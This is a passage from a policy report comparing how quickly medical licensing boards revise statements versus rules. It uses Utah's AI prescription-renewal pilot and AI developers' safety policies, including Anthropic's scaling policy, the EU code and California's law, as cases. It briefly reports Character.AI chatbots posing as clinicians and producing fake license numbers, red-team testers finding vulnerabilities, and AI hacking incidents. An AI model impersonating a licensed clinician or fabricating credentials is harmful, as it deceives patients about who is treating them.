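The tools have also improved since the committee wrote that they could not yet replace a physician's professional judgment. In January 2026, 21 months later, OpenEvidence reported that its AI tool for clinicians had scored 100% on questions in the style of the national medical licensing exam. Exam questions supply the relevant facts, which real patients often do not, so a perfect score does not show that the tool is safe in practice. But a doctor reviewing such an accurate tool will see few mistakes and may stop looking for them, which makes it harder to assume that she will catch them. By June 2026, 81% of physicians used AI, according to a national survey, more than double the 2023 rate.

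Boards can discipline only people who hold a license, which is a further problem when no clinician is involved. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI to stop its chatbots from posing as clinicians. Test bots had produced fake Pennsylvania license numbers on request.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it temporarily waive regulations so that companies could test AI products. The office and the division that licenses doctors are both part of the Department of Commerce, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). On January 6, 2026, the day the FDA issued its revised guidance, the state signed an agreement with the company Doctronic.

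A patient confirms her identity on Doctronic's website. A chatbot asks about her medicines and medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes her to a doctor at the company's telehealth service (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). Under the agreement, the system cannot start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

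Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases:

1. A licensed physician reviews and approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. The system issues the renewal and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards.
3. The system renews prescriptions largely on its own, and clinicians check a random sample.

Doctronic has to show consistent safety in each phase before it moves to the next.

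The medical licensing board learned of the program only after it was live. On April 20 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the AI office and strongly recommended that the state suspend the program immediately, pending further discussion. Eleven of the 14 members signed the letter. They objected that nobody had consulted them and argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because the doctor may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects or new drug interactions, and check that the medicine still works. Without these checks, a patient could stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

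The licensing division and the AI office refused the next day. They said that physicians still approved every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and prompted many of its safeguards, and that the state received monthly reports and could change or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks. They called the board's role advisory and invited it to review the data and comment on future proposals. They also reminded the members that such letters should come out of public meetings. Because the board could only advise, a formal position statement would have had no more force over Doctronic than the letter did.

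Neither side answered the other's best point. The board did not mention the phases, report any patient harmed, or say how often doctors make a fresh assessment before approving a refill. The state defended phase one, but the board's argument applies mainly to phase three. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the system renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and makes a dangerous mistake in ten, and clinicians check a random 5%. They would find about one of those mistakes every two months, with a 60% chance of finding none in any given month. Over a year the sample would give a rough estimate of the error rate, but it would not help most of the patients affected.

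The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to News From The States, although outside testers who deliberately attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities. The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence about phase three, because in phase one a doctor can stop a bad renewal before it causes an incident. A better measure is how often doctors disagree with the system and how serious the disagreements are. The state collects that information and promised to review it with the board.

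Relations seem to have improved a little. By August, Sherman listed oversight of the pilot and a joint learning agenda with the AI office among the Utah board's activities. But in July the Associated Press reported that the five specialists then overseeing the program included no doctors, and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking only for himself, said members had effectively been told they had no say.

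### Outside groups and new pilots

The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the Utah board on June 25, asking it to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. On July 30, eleven organizations, including unions, patient advocates and the consumer group Public Citizen (2026), went further. They urged the Federation of State Medical Boards to have its members oppose AI renewal systems until the systems' legality and safety had been reviewed.

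The letter proposes five principles. A licensed clinician should meaningfully review each patient's circumstances, and there should be a record of when the clinician overrode the software. Patients should know when AI is involved and how much a physician reviews. Companies should keep records that a board could use in an investigation, and boards should work with federal regulators when a product may be a device. The organizations also warned that reviewers in busy settings face pressure to approve what the software proposes, so even in phase one, review could become a formality.

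Their complaint about evidence is sound. Much of the published support for these systems comes from simulations and from the companies themselves. The letter cites an article on Utah's pilot co-written by Sara Gerke, a law professor who had served on the committee that wrote the federation's 2024 policy. The organizations would stop the pilots until the missing evidence exists, whereas Utah set up the pilots to produce it. Keeping Doctronic in phase one until the state had published the disagreement rates would partly satisfy both, provided the doctors' reviews were genuine. The demand for better records makes sense whichever side is right, since a board cannot investigate a decision that left no record.

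The FDA might have settled the question by treating Doctronic as a device. The decision support exemption covers software for professionals, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to device software for patients. A chatbot that patients use directly therefore seems to fall outside the exemption. But Doctronic regards its system as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signaled it did not plan to intervene.

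Utah then widened the experiment. In October it approved three more pilots, for first prescriptions of acne treatment, for refills, and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). These could also lead to care without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). Nolla Health's acne service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The state approved it less than six months after reassuring the medical board in April that Doctronic's system could not start a new prescription. By October, two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

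Other states are copying the approach. By June 2026, Delaware, Kansas, Texas and Utah had enacted programs that relax rules for health care AI, and seven more states had bills pending. Sherman asks who acts as gatekeeper in each, because in Utah it was the AI office and not the medical board. A policy of licensing only humans would not settle that question, because Utah waived the license requirement for Doctronic instead of granting it a license. Washington's commission is drafting such a policy, and the AMA has adopted one for the medical profession.

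### The federation's next text

In May 2026 the federation adopted a report on "oversight of clinical decision making". Hooper Lundy's *FSMB Sharpens Regulator Focus on Corporate Influence* explains that the report is about pressure on doctors from employers, investors and insurers. But it bears on AI in one respect, because the federation wants boards to act against the organizations that constrain doctors instead of holding only employees responsible. The federation's 2024 AI policy made the physician ultimately responsible, even though a hospital often chooses the software and sets the pace of work. A doctor who has to clear a queue of AI recommendations in too little time could cite the 2026 report in her defense.

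The federation has yet to write the text that does concern software. On May 19, four weeks after the exchange of letters in Utah, it announced a workgroup on regulating AI in medical practice (FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026)). The workgroup will write a report with recommendations or model guidelines for boards, focusing on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision. It will also examine services sold directly to patients and state programs that waive rules. Christy Valentine Theard, who chairs the federation's board and helped write the 2024 policy, said in the announcement that state boards needed clear, practical guidance.

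Sherman's timeline includes a symposium in fall 2026 and a report to the House of Delegates in April 2027. The workgroup seems not to have published a draft by early December 2026. If the House adopts the report on schedule, three years will have passed since the first AI policy, compared with eight years between the last two telemedicine models.

Whether that is timely depends on the starting date. If the count starts with Utah's launch in January 2026, the federation would have taken 15 months, well within the two-year limit. Boards would then have to adopt the text. Among boards that issued telemedicine statements soon after the 2014 model, the median lag was seven months, so a board that moved as fast would finish about 22 months after the launch. Most boards will probably take longer, since that median covers only the quick ones. If the count starts in 2018, when the FDA cleared its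 first autonomous device, the federation would have taken nine years, though few doctors used such tools then and a board could reasonably have waited.

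## How fast statements change compared with rules, and what difference it makes

The Federation of State Medical Boards may take three years to replace its AI policy, and Washington's medical commission has allowed about two years to rewrite a chapter of rules. These two examples cannot show whether statements usually change faster than rules. Researchers have timed thousands of federal and state rules and measured how long clinical guidelines stay valid, but hardly anyone seems to have timed licensing boards' statements.

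### What the cross-state surveys counted

*State Occupational and Physical Therapy Telehealth Laws and Regulations* (Bierman, Kwong and Calouro, 2018) surveyed telehealth policy in every state as of August 2018. At least two researchers searched each state's statutes and regulations for words such as "telehealth", "video" and "supervision". They also scanned the therapy boards' websites, because boards sometimes publish guidance outside the statutes and regulations.

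Twenty states had regulations on telehealth for occupational therapists, and 17 had statutes. For physical therapists, 24 had regulations and 34 had statutes, although 11 of those 34 had only joined a compact that lets therapists practice across state lines. States tended to use a statute or a regulation but not both, with no apparent pattern in which one they chose. Thirteen states had neither for occupational therapists, and nine had neither for physical therapists.

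Those counts have no separate category for statements. For example, the survey cites a guidance document from Virginia's physical therapy board but reports it as part of the state's policy. It also records what was in force on one date, not when each state adopted it, so it cannot show whether statements or rules were more current. Most states required no more of a remote therapist than of one working in person, so the choice between a statement and a rule may have mattered little to patients.

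A newer survey covers prescribing buprenorphine, a drug for opioid addiction, to Medicaid patients entirely by telemedicine. *State Tele-Buprenorphine Prescribing Policies by Medical Professional Type* (Sousa, Landis and colleagues, 2026) rated the policies of the 50 states and the District of Columbia as of August 2025, with separate ratings for doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The top rating was for explicit support, followed by policies that neither supported nor barred the practice, and then by policies that imposed burdensome conditions. The bottom rating was for prohibitions and, for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, requirements for in-person supervision. The researchers used "unclear" sparingly, for states with no relevant policy.

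Six states barred all three professions from this kind of prescribing: Alabama, Arkansas, Georgia, Indiana, Louisiana and North Dakota. Policies were generally stricter or less clear for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who now write most buprenorphine prescriptions.

The researchers combined statutes, regulations, Medicaid policies and agency guidance, and where these conflicted they applied the most restrictive one. That is sensible for estimating what a cautious clinician would do, but it means that a nonbinding statement stricter than the law could lower a state's rating as much as a prohibition could. North Carolina's six-month position against remote prescribing of controlled substances might have counted as a ban. Sousa and colleagues suggest that some restrictions may be left over from laws that predate the federal changes of 2020, which would be drift, but their ratings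 do not record when the laws were passed.

CCHP's telehealth tracker gives dates for a few statements. Colorado's medical board had a telehealth policy dated August 2015, and the version in the tracker is dated August 2021. The newer version came 17 months after the pandemic began and has a passage on public health emergencies, so the revision was probably timely. In January 2026 the tracker still listed a teletherapy policy from Colorado's psychology board dated February 2018. That policy refers therapists to article 43 of the state's professional code, which the legislature renumbered in 2019.

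### How long rules take

Many legal scholars argue that federal rule-making has "ossified". On this view, courts, Congress and the White House have added so many checks since the mid-1970s that agencies take too long to make rules, give up on some, and issue guidance instead. If they are right, boards have a good reason to prefer statements.

The most careful test of the claim is *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012), which measured the time from published proposal to final rule for rules that the US Department of the Interior proposed between 1950 and 1990. Before 1976, the department finished about 80% of its rules within 200 days and 90% within a year. From 1976 on, it finished about 40% within 200 days and 65% within a year, and took roughly two years to reach 90%.

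Rule-making slowed but remained usable. Only 17 rules, fewer than 1%, took five years or more. The department issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period, and it abandoned about the same share of its proposals in both periods, 11% to 12%. Some of the extra time went into explanation. The average proposal from the National Park Service grew from 1,161 words to 3,206, and the average final rule from 849 words to 4,014, partly because the agency now had to answer comments. North Carolina's medical board, by contrast, gave no reason when it tightened its statement on prescribing.

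Yackee and Yackee also looked for a shift toward guidance. They found no general rise in regulations published without public comment, and the Fish and Wildlife Service's news releases peaked in the late 1970s and then fell. They acknowledge that agencies can also use manuals, letters and speeches, which no single source tracks. An agency avoiding the rule-making process would probably use those, so this part of the test is weak.

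Defenders of the ossification thesis have replied that the delays are serious by any plausible standard. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* points to a "veritable army" of experts on particular agencies who blame ossification for serious problems. Expert opinion is weaker evidence than a count of rules, but the count leaves out the drafting done before an agency publishes a proposal, and it mixes routine rules with contested ones.

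Studies of major rules give longer times. *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, describes a study by the consumer group Public Citizen that found federal rules with large economic effects took about two and a half years on average, and more than four when the agency first published an advance notice. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* covers 361 such rules issued between 2005 and 2014 and reports a median time of 401 days from the first official listing.

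Much of the gap between those figures probably comes from comparing an average with a median. Forty of the rules in Cato's sample took more than five years, and a few very slow rules raise an average much more than a median. Each figure also supports the position of the group that published it, since Public Citizen wants stronger regulation and Cato wants less. The differences between agencies are more informative. The federal agency that runs Medicare typically needed just over a year, whereas the workplace safety agency finished only four major rules in the period and took an average of a decade on each. The workplace safety agency works slowly because it expects heavy opposition from industry.

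Evidence from the states is more applicable to licensing boards. Yackee and Yackee (2024), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 agency leaders in all 50 states and concluded that state agencies issue many rules and appear to do so quickly. Boushey and McGrath (2024), in *Rulemaking Speed in the US States*, used records of more than 250,000 state rules from 1993 to 2009 and found longer delays in states with more professional legislatures and stronger oversight of agencies. State rule-making could be fairly quick overall and still be slower where more people have to approve it, so the two findings are compatible. The survey relies on what officials reported about their own agencies, and the records are now at least 17 years old.

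Some studies have found little evidence that procedure slows rulemaking. Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, published a review of earlier research that cites an analysis of 150 environmental rules, which found barely any link between White House review and delay. The review also describes a comparison of states in which party politics, not procedure, affected the pace.

### How often agencies revise rules

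Federal agencies revise many of their rules, which reduces the risk that a rule will become badly out of date. In *Dynamic Rulemaking* (2017), Wagner, West and colleagues traced 183 rules from four programs at three federal agencies, going back to the mid-1970s. The agencies had revised 73% of the rules at least once and had issued 462 revisions in all. The Environmental Protection Agency had revised nearly 90% of its rules in the sample, and the workplace safety and communications agencies had each revised a little over half of theirs.

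Many of the revisions were tiny, such as correcting "of" to "or" in a table heading. But the workplace safety agency also changed "should" to "shall" in a standard for concrete construction and called the old wording a technical error, although the new word apparently turned advice into a requirement. Agencies often made changes without inviting comment, under an exception for cases where comment is unnecessary. Rule-making does not always protect people from unannounced changes like the one North Carolina's medical board made in 2023.

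Regulated companies and other interest groups prompted many of the revisions, and agencies rarely cited a formal duty to review old rules. Wagner and colleagues suggest that waiting for complaints may be more efficient than reviewing everything, but warn that well-organized groups benefit most. Christopher Walker, who reviewed the study on Jotwell, thinks its findings could equally support formal, agency-wide review. He argues that formal review matters all the more if interest groups distort the revisions. If they do not, he argues, formal review would add little work for agencies that already review their rules well and would help the others. The licensing boards' record also supports scheduled review. Nebraska's nursing board and the genetics college's working group both depended on someone raising a question, whereas the Texas nursing board found things to change in nearly half of its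 scheduled reviews.

Some states require regular reviews of their rules. Alabama staggers its reviews so that each rule is reviewed every five years, according to the Mercatus Center, a research center that generally favors less regulation. A 50-state comparison, *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, found that sunset provisions, under which a rule lapses unless the agency renews it, were the most effective way to reduce the amount of regulation. The study measured how much regulation a state had, not how current it was, so a state could do well by letting useful rules expire.

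The federal study counts revisions but does not date the events that made them necessary, so it cannot show how long agencies took to respond. An agency that corrected a rule after ten years would look as active as one that corrected it within a month.

### Timing statements by the same clock

Yackee and Yackee measure the time from a public draft to a final text. This measure also works for statements if a board dates its drafts. The table shows this time for the North Carolina medical board's telemedicine statement and for several rules. The figure for an ordinary state rule comes from the Missouri Department of Agriculture's *Typical Timeline for Rulemaking*.

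| Text | Time from public draft to final text |
|---|---|
| North Carolina statement, 2010 | 7 to 10 months |
| North Carolina statement, 2019 | About 2 months |
| North Carolina statement, 2023 | At least 4.8 months |
| Texas medical board's permanent telemedicine rule, 2015 | Less than 100 days |
| Typical Missouri rule | 166 to 269 days in all, until it takes effect |
| District of Columbia telemedicine regulation, 2017 | 22 months, until it took effect |

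The times taken for statements and rules overlap. A statement can be quick, but North Carolina twice took longer over one than Texas took over a binding rule. The sample is far too small for an average, and it leaves out the legal and economic work that comes before a proposed rule. It also leaves out small corrections, such as North Carolina's in 2024, where statements have a clear advantage because the board can skip publishing a draft.

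The larger delays came before drafting began. The policy committee of North Carolina's medical board took up telemedicine 30 months after the pandemic began, and the work then took 12 months. The national federation waited longer to appoint its workgroup than the workgroup needed to finish. Each of Washington's two medical boards took more than six months to issue even a short notice withdrawing an outdated statement. A board that chooses a statement over a rule may save several months of procedure, but it can lose years if it doesn't notice that the text needs revising.

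### How quickly clinical guidance goes out of date

Medical researchers have studied a closely related question, how long a guideline stays valid. They use survival analysis, a statistical method also used to estimate how long patients live after treatment. In both cases, a study usually ends while some patients are still alive or some guidelines are still valid. Leaving out the guidelines that are still valid would make guidelines seem shorter-lived than they are, and treating them as valid forever would make guidelines seem longer-lived.

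The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier method, which recalculates the surviving share each time a statement becomes outdated, counting only those still under observation. Suppose researchers follow ten statements. One becomes outdated after 12 months, leaving 90%. Two others drop out of the study at 20 months, still valid. At 30 months one of the remaining seven becomes outdated, so the researchers multiply 90% by six-sevenths and get 77%. The median lifespan is the time at which the surviving share reaches 50%.

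In 2001 Paul Shekelle and colleagues reassessed 17 guidelines that a US federal health agency had issued. They surveyed members of the panels that wrote them and searched for newer evidence. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the researchers could not decide about the last. They estimated that a tenth of the guidelines were out of date after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years, and they advised checking guidelines every three years.

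Laura Martínez García and colleagues followed individual recommendations instead of whole guidelines. Their protocol, *Strategies to assess the validity of recommendations*, measures the time from when a guideline's writers began their search for evidence, rather than from publication, until the first important new study appears that could change the recommendation. In 2014 they reported results for 113 recommendations from four Spanish guidelines. About 92% were still valid after one year, 81% after three and 78% after four. They concluded that waiting more than three years to review a guideline may be too long.

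By that estimate, about a fifth of a clinical text would be outdated by its review under North Carolina's four-year schedule. Washington's nursing board allows five years between reviews. But a board's statement mostly describes professional duties, which change more slowly than evidence about treatments, so the estimate probably overstates how quickly a statement becomes outdated.

A newer study, *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024), supports that distinction. It examined 1,182 recommendations from NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England. NICE treated its COVID-19 guidelines as "living" texts, so it could update a single recommendation at any time. The median recommendation lasted 739 days, or about two years, compared with five years in an earlier study of ordinary NICE guidelines. Recommendations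 about drugs lasted a median of 335 days, compared with 739 for those about how to organize services. Recommendations based on numerical evidence lasted a median of 321 days, compared with 739 for those based on a committee's consensus.

The consensus figure does not prove that consensus was more reliable. A new trial gives NICE a reason to reopen a recommendation based on trials, but few events would so clearly contradict a committee's judgment. Board statements rest almost entirely on judgment, so they too can stay in place after they stop being useful. The NICE study also ended in August 2022, only 30 months after the first guidelines appeared, and it counted withdrawals as major changes. Many recommendations ended at the same time, probably because NICE withdrew whole guidelines at once.

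NICE published an update an average of 29 days after identifying the need for one, which is the more useful result for boards. Staff searched for new evidence every week, checked relevant trials every month, and could convene a standing panel of experts. Few licensing boards have the resources to do that for all their statements. But a board could assign someone to watch for new statutes and federal policies on a few fast-moving subjects. This would probably have shortened the wait in North Carolina more than a faster drafting procedure would.

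### Regulators outside the United States

A national regulator does not have to wait for a federation's model, but it is not necessarily prompt. Britain's pharmacy regulator, the General Pharmaceutical Council, issued guidance on selling medicines at a distance, including online, in April 2015. It revised the guidance in April 2019, March 2022 and February 2025, after 48, 35 and 35 months. The latest version tightened the checks on high-risk medicines, so that a prescriber can no longer rely on an online questionnaire alone. It came 17 months after the weight-loss injection Wegovy went on sale in Britain, so the update was timely if that launch counts as the material change.

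The Medical Board of Australia was much slower. Its guidelines on consultations by technology dated from January 2012, and their replacement took effect 140 months later, in September 2023. Counted from March 2020, the revision lag was 42 months, the same as for North Carolina's medical board, even though Australia had a single text for the whole country.

In Brazil, a national council regulates each health profession. *Three decades of telemedicine in Brazil* (Silva, da Silva and colleagues, 2020) identifies 31 council texts on telemedicine up to 2018, 21 of them from the medical council. In February 2019 that council authorized remote consultations between doctors and patients. Some doctors and state councils objected that there had been too little discussion and that financial interests had outweighed ethics, and the national council revoked its resolution. Remote consultations remained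 forbidden until March 2020, when a ministry order, followed by a law in April, allowed them for the duration of the pandemic emergency. The council could change its text easily, but it needed the profession's support to keep the change.

### Effects on patients

The best available evidence on outcomes concerns what a policy requires, not what kind of document contains it. Yen and colleagues found that cancer patients used telehealth less under stricter emergency orders, though region may explain the difference. Sousa and colleagues cite research showing that patients who receive buprenorphine by telemedicine are more likely to stay in treatment. If so, some patients probably drop out of care in states that forbid prescribing it this way. However, their own survey covered only policies and did not measure how many patients received the drug or died without it.

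Neither study isolates the effect of using a statement rather than a rule, and nobody seems to have done so for telehealth. A researcher would need to find two places with similar wording, one in a statement and the other in a rule, or a board that moved its wording from one form to the other. Maine's medical boards roughly made such a move when they based a 2016 rule partly on the medical board's 2014 guidelines, as did the District of Columbia when it followed a 2014 policy with a regulation in 2017. Insurance claims from before and after these changes could show whether doctors behaved differently once the text was binding. Both places also changed some of the content, so the comparison would be rough.

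A statement can have large effects without legal force, as the North Carolina medical board's did when it halted executions in 2007. It is less clear whether ordinary statements change what doctors do, but the board's telemedicine statement may offer a way to test this. For six months from September 2023, it was stricter than federal policy on prescribing controlled substances remotely. The state's prescription reporting system records controlled drugs, so researchers could take doctors who worked mainly by telemedicine and compare their prescribing before, during and after those six months, using neighboring states as a control. A fall followed by a recovery would suggest that doctors read the statement and followed it. No change might mean that they ignored it or, since the board did not announce the stricter wording, that they never knew about it.

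## What the record means for AI governance

Many proposals for governing AI rely on documents that their writers can revise quickly. Supporters argue that the technology changes too fast for ordinary rule-making, which is also why licensing boards chose statements rather than rules for telemedicine. Boards have been revising such documents for decades, whereas the oldest safety policy from a major AI developer dates only from September 2023.

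### Where the idea comes from

Legal scholars call it the "pacing problem" when a technology develops faster than the law that covers it. Marchant, in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, expects soft law, such as professional guidelines, private standards and codes of conduct, to fill most of the gap between technology and law for AI. He considers it a "second-best approach" because governments cannot enforce it directly, but thinks insurers and others can enforce it indirectly. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* gives an example of indirect enforcement from stem cell research, where the top journals require scientists to show that they followed agreed standards.

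Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant built a database of 634 AI soft-law programs published between 2001 and 2019. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, they report that about 90% of the programs date from 2017 to 2019 and that governments created 36%. Only about 30% (roughly 190) publicly mention any way of enforcing or implementing them. That figure counts committees and internal procedures as well as outside checks, so the share with real consequences for breaking a promise is probably lower. Gutierrez and Marchant do not report how many programs had been revised.

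McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, studied whether United States federal agencies update their rules as knowledge improves. They counted an initiative as planned adaptation only if an agency had committed in advance to re-examine a policy from scratch and someone made a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review. Only five of the 32 initiatives they examined met both conditions. These covered air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety after approval, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. Six of the rejected initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and they could not confirm that anyone had carried out those reviews.

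The Environmental Protection Agency's air quality program is the most developed of the five. Congress requires the agency to review each standard every five years, but the agency has missed that deadline and began several reviews only after lawsuits. Even so, it revised its standard for airborne particles three times between 1980 and 2009, shifting from visible smoke to ever smaller particles as studies linked them to illness. Congress also paid for extra research timed to inform the reviews.

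McCray and colleagues noticed that outsiders, usually Congress, had imposed these systems on the agencies. In all five, the people who gathered the evidence worked separately from those who decided whether to change the rule. For example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration regulates the aircraft. Funding also mattered, as reviews of human nutrition standards stopped following a regular cycle after their core funding ended in 1995.

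The Texas nursing board rereads all its statements every January but seems to have no systematic way of finding new evidence, so it would meet only the first of the two conditions. Later researchers have applied the idea to newer technologies. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), the report of a 2016 conference, covers self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

### One developer's policy

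Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has a voluntary policy on preventing catastrophic harm from its systems that has influenced both competitors and lawmakers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks of this kind as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which seems to be the latest version, calls itself a "living document". The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed.

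The table uses that record and the company's web page on the policy. The last column is a judgment about whether each version required more or less of the company.

| Version | Effective date | Days since the previous version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | – | First version. Commits the company to pause if its safeguards are not ready | – |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | 392 | Tests every six months instead of three. General standards replace some specific tests and safeguards. Adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Mostly looser |
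| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | 167 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programs. Drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mostly tighter |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | 44 | Stops requiring one security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | 286 | Separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Adds regular risk reports and published safety goals | Looser on pausing, tighter on disclosure |
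| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | 37 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and the company's freedom to pause at any time | Little change |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | 27 | Lets the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | 27 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | 43 | Narrows the AI research threshold. Requires the company to show complete risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all cleared staff, and to disclose when it has removed material from the public version | Mostly looser |

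Anthropic has avoided leaving an old text in place. The average interval between its versions was 128 days and the median about 44, whereas North Carolina's medical board let more than four years pass between most versions of its telemedicine statement.

Anthropic also records its own lapses. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and it extended the limit to six months in the new version of its policy. It said the shorter limit led to rushed, lower-quality tests, which is plausible. But Anthropic itself judged how serious the lapse was and relaxed the requirement, whereas outsiders could sue EPA when it missed its deadlines.

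The most important change came in version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has promised to delay only in particular situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or when all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace.

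Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy. The company had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He acknowledged that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. A doctor who treated a board's statement as permanent would make the same mistake.

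The AI research threshold is an example of frequent revision working well. In version 3.0, Anthropic described AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace at which AI improves or merely doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified 37 days later that it meant the first. The difference is large. In the company's example, training resources and efficiency together normally grow ninefold in a year, so doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth (nine times nine) in a year.

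Version 3.4 narrowed the threshold again. AI tools could now speed up research dramatically without crossing it if other obstacles kept overall progress at its old pace. Not long afterward, on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model did not meet it.

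Both can be true, but the policy does not make clear what follows if they are. Version 3.4 requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report once a *model* crosses the threshold, but the filing concerned the company's overall rate of progress. On November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy would have required a delay only in the situations described above, so the pause seems to have been voluntary.

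Anthropic records no public comment period for any of the nine versions. Readers influenced version 3.1, but only after version 3.0 was in force.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The details are in a code of practice, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline. Independent experts led the drafting, which involved nearly 1,000 participants and three public drafts. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of the most powerful models.

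Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers have to show it another way. Under the timetable in the 2024 Act, the Commission could fine these companies from August 2, 2026.

The Act directs the Commission's AI Office to encourage review of the code "as appropriate", particularly as technical standards emerge, but sets no date. The safety chapter, by contrast, requires each signatory to reassess its own safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate, for example after a serious incident. The signatory must give each update a date, a version number and an explanation, and send the AI Office a complete copy within five business days.

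### California's law

California took a third approach in Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must review the framework at least once a year and, if they materially change it, publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

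Lawmakers expected the evidence to be incomplete. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law is meant to generate evidence for later policies. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

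Within nine months, a gap appeared in California's law when it did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Senator Scott Wiener, the law's sponsor, thought it had been a mistake to settle for a narrower law than the bill Newsom had vetoed. By the start of December, the state's attorney general and a state senator were introducing a bill to strengthen the safeguards and set "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026). If the legislature passes it in 2027, the change could come within the two-year limit for a timely update, though two years is generous for this technology.

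### Five features from the boards' record

The boards' successes and failures suggest five features that a revisable text should have. None of the three AI instruments has all of them.

| Feature | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | European code | California law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review date with a published outcome | No date for the policy itself | Yearly for developers' frameworks, none for the code | Yearly for developers' frameworks, but only changes are published |
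| Events that trigger early review | For analysis of a new model, not for the policy | Yes, for developers' frameworks | Each developer chooses its own |
| Comment before a substantive change | No | Three drafts in 2024–2025, but nothing equivalent for developers' frameworks | Through the legislature for the law, none for frameworks |
| Automatic withdrawal when superseded | A new version replaces the old one. No provision for later laws | Loses its legal role when an official European standard replaces it | No |
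| Body able to enforce | The company's own board and trust | European Commission, under the Act | State attorney general |

**Review dates.** North Carolina's medical board apparently missed a review date it had promised, while the Texas nursing board keeps to its schedule and reports even the reviews that lead to no changes. California should require AI developers to report such reviews too. Under current law, a developer that reviews its framework and leaves it unchanged doesn't have to tell the public, so outsiders can't know whether an unchanged framework was reviewed.

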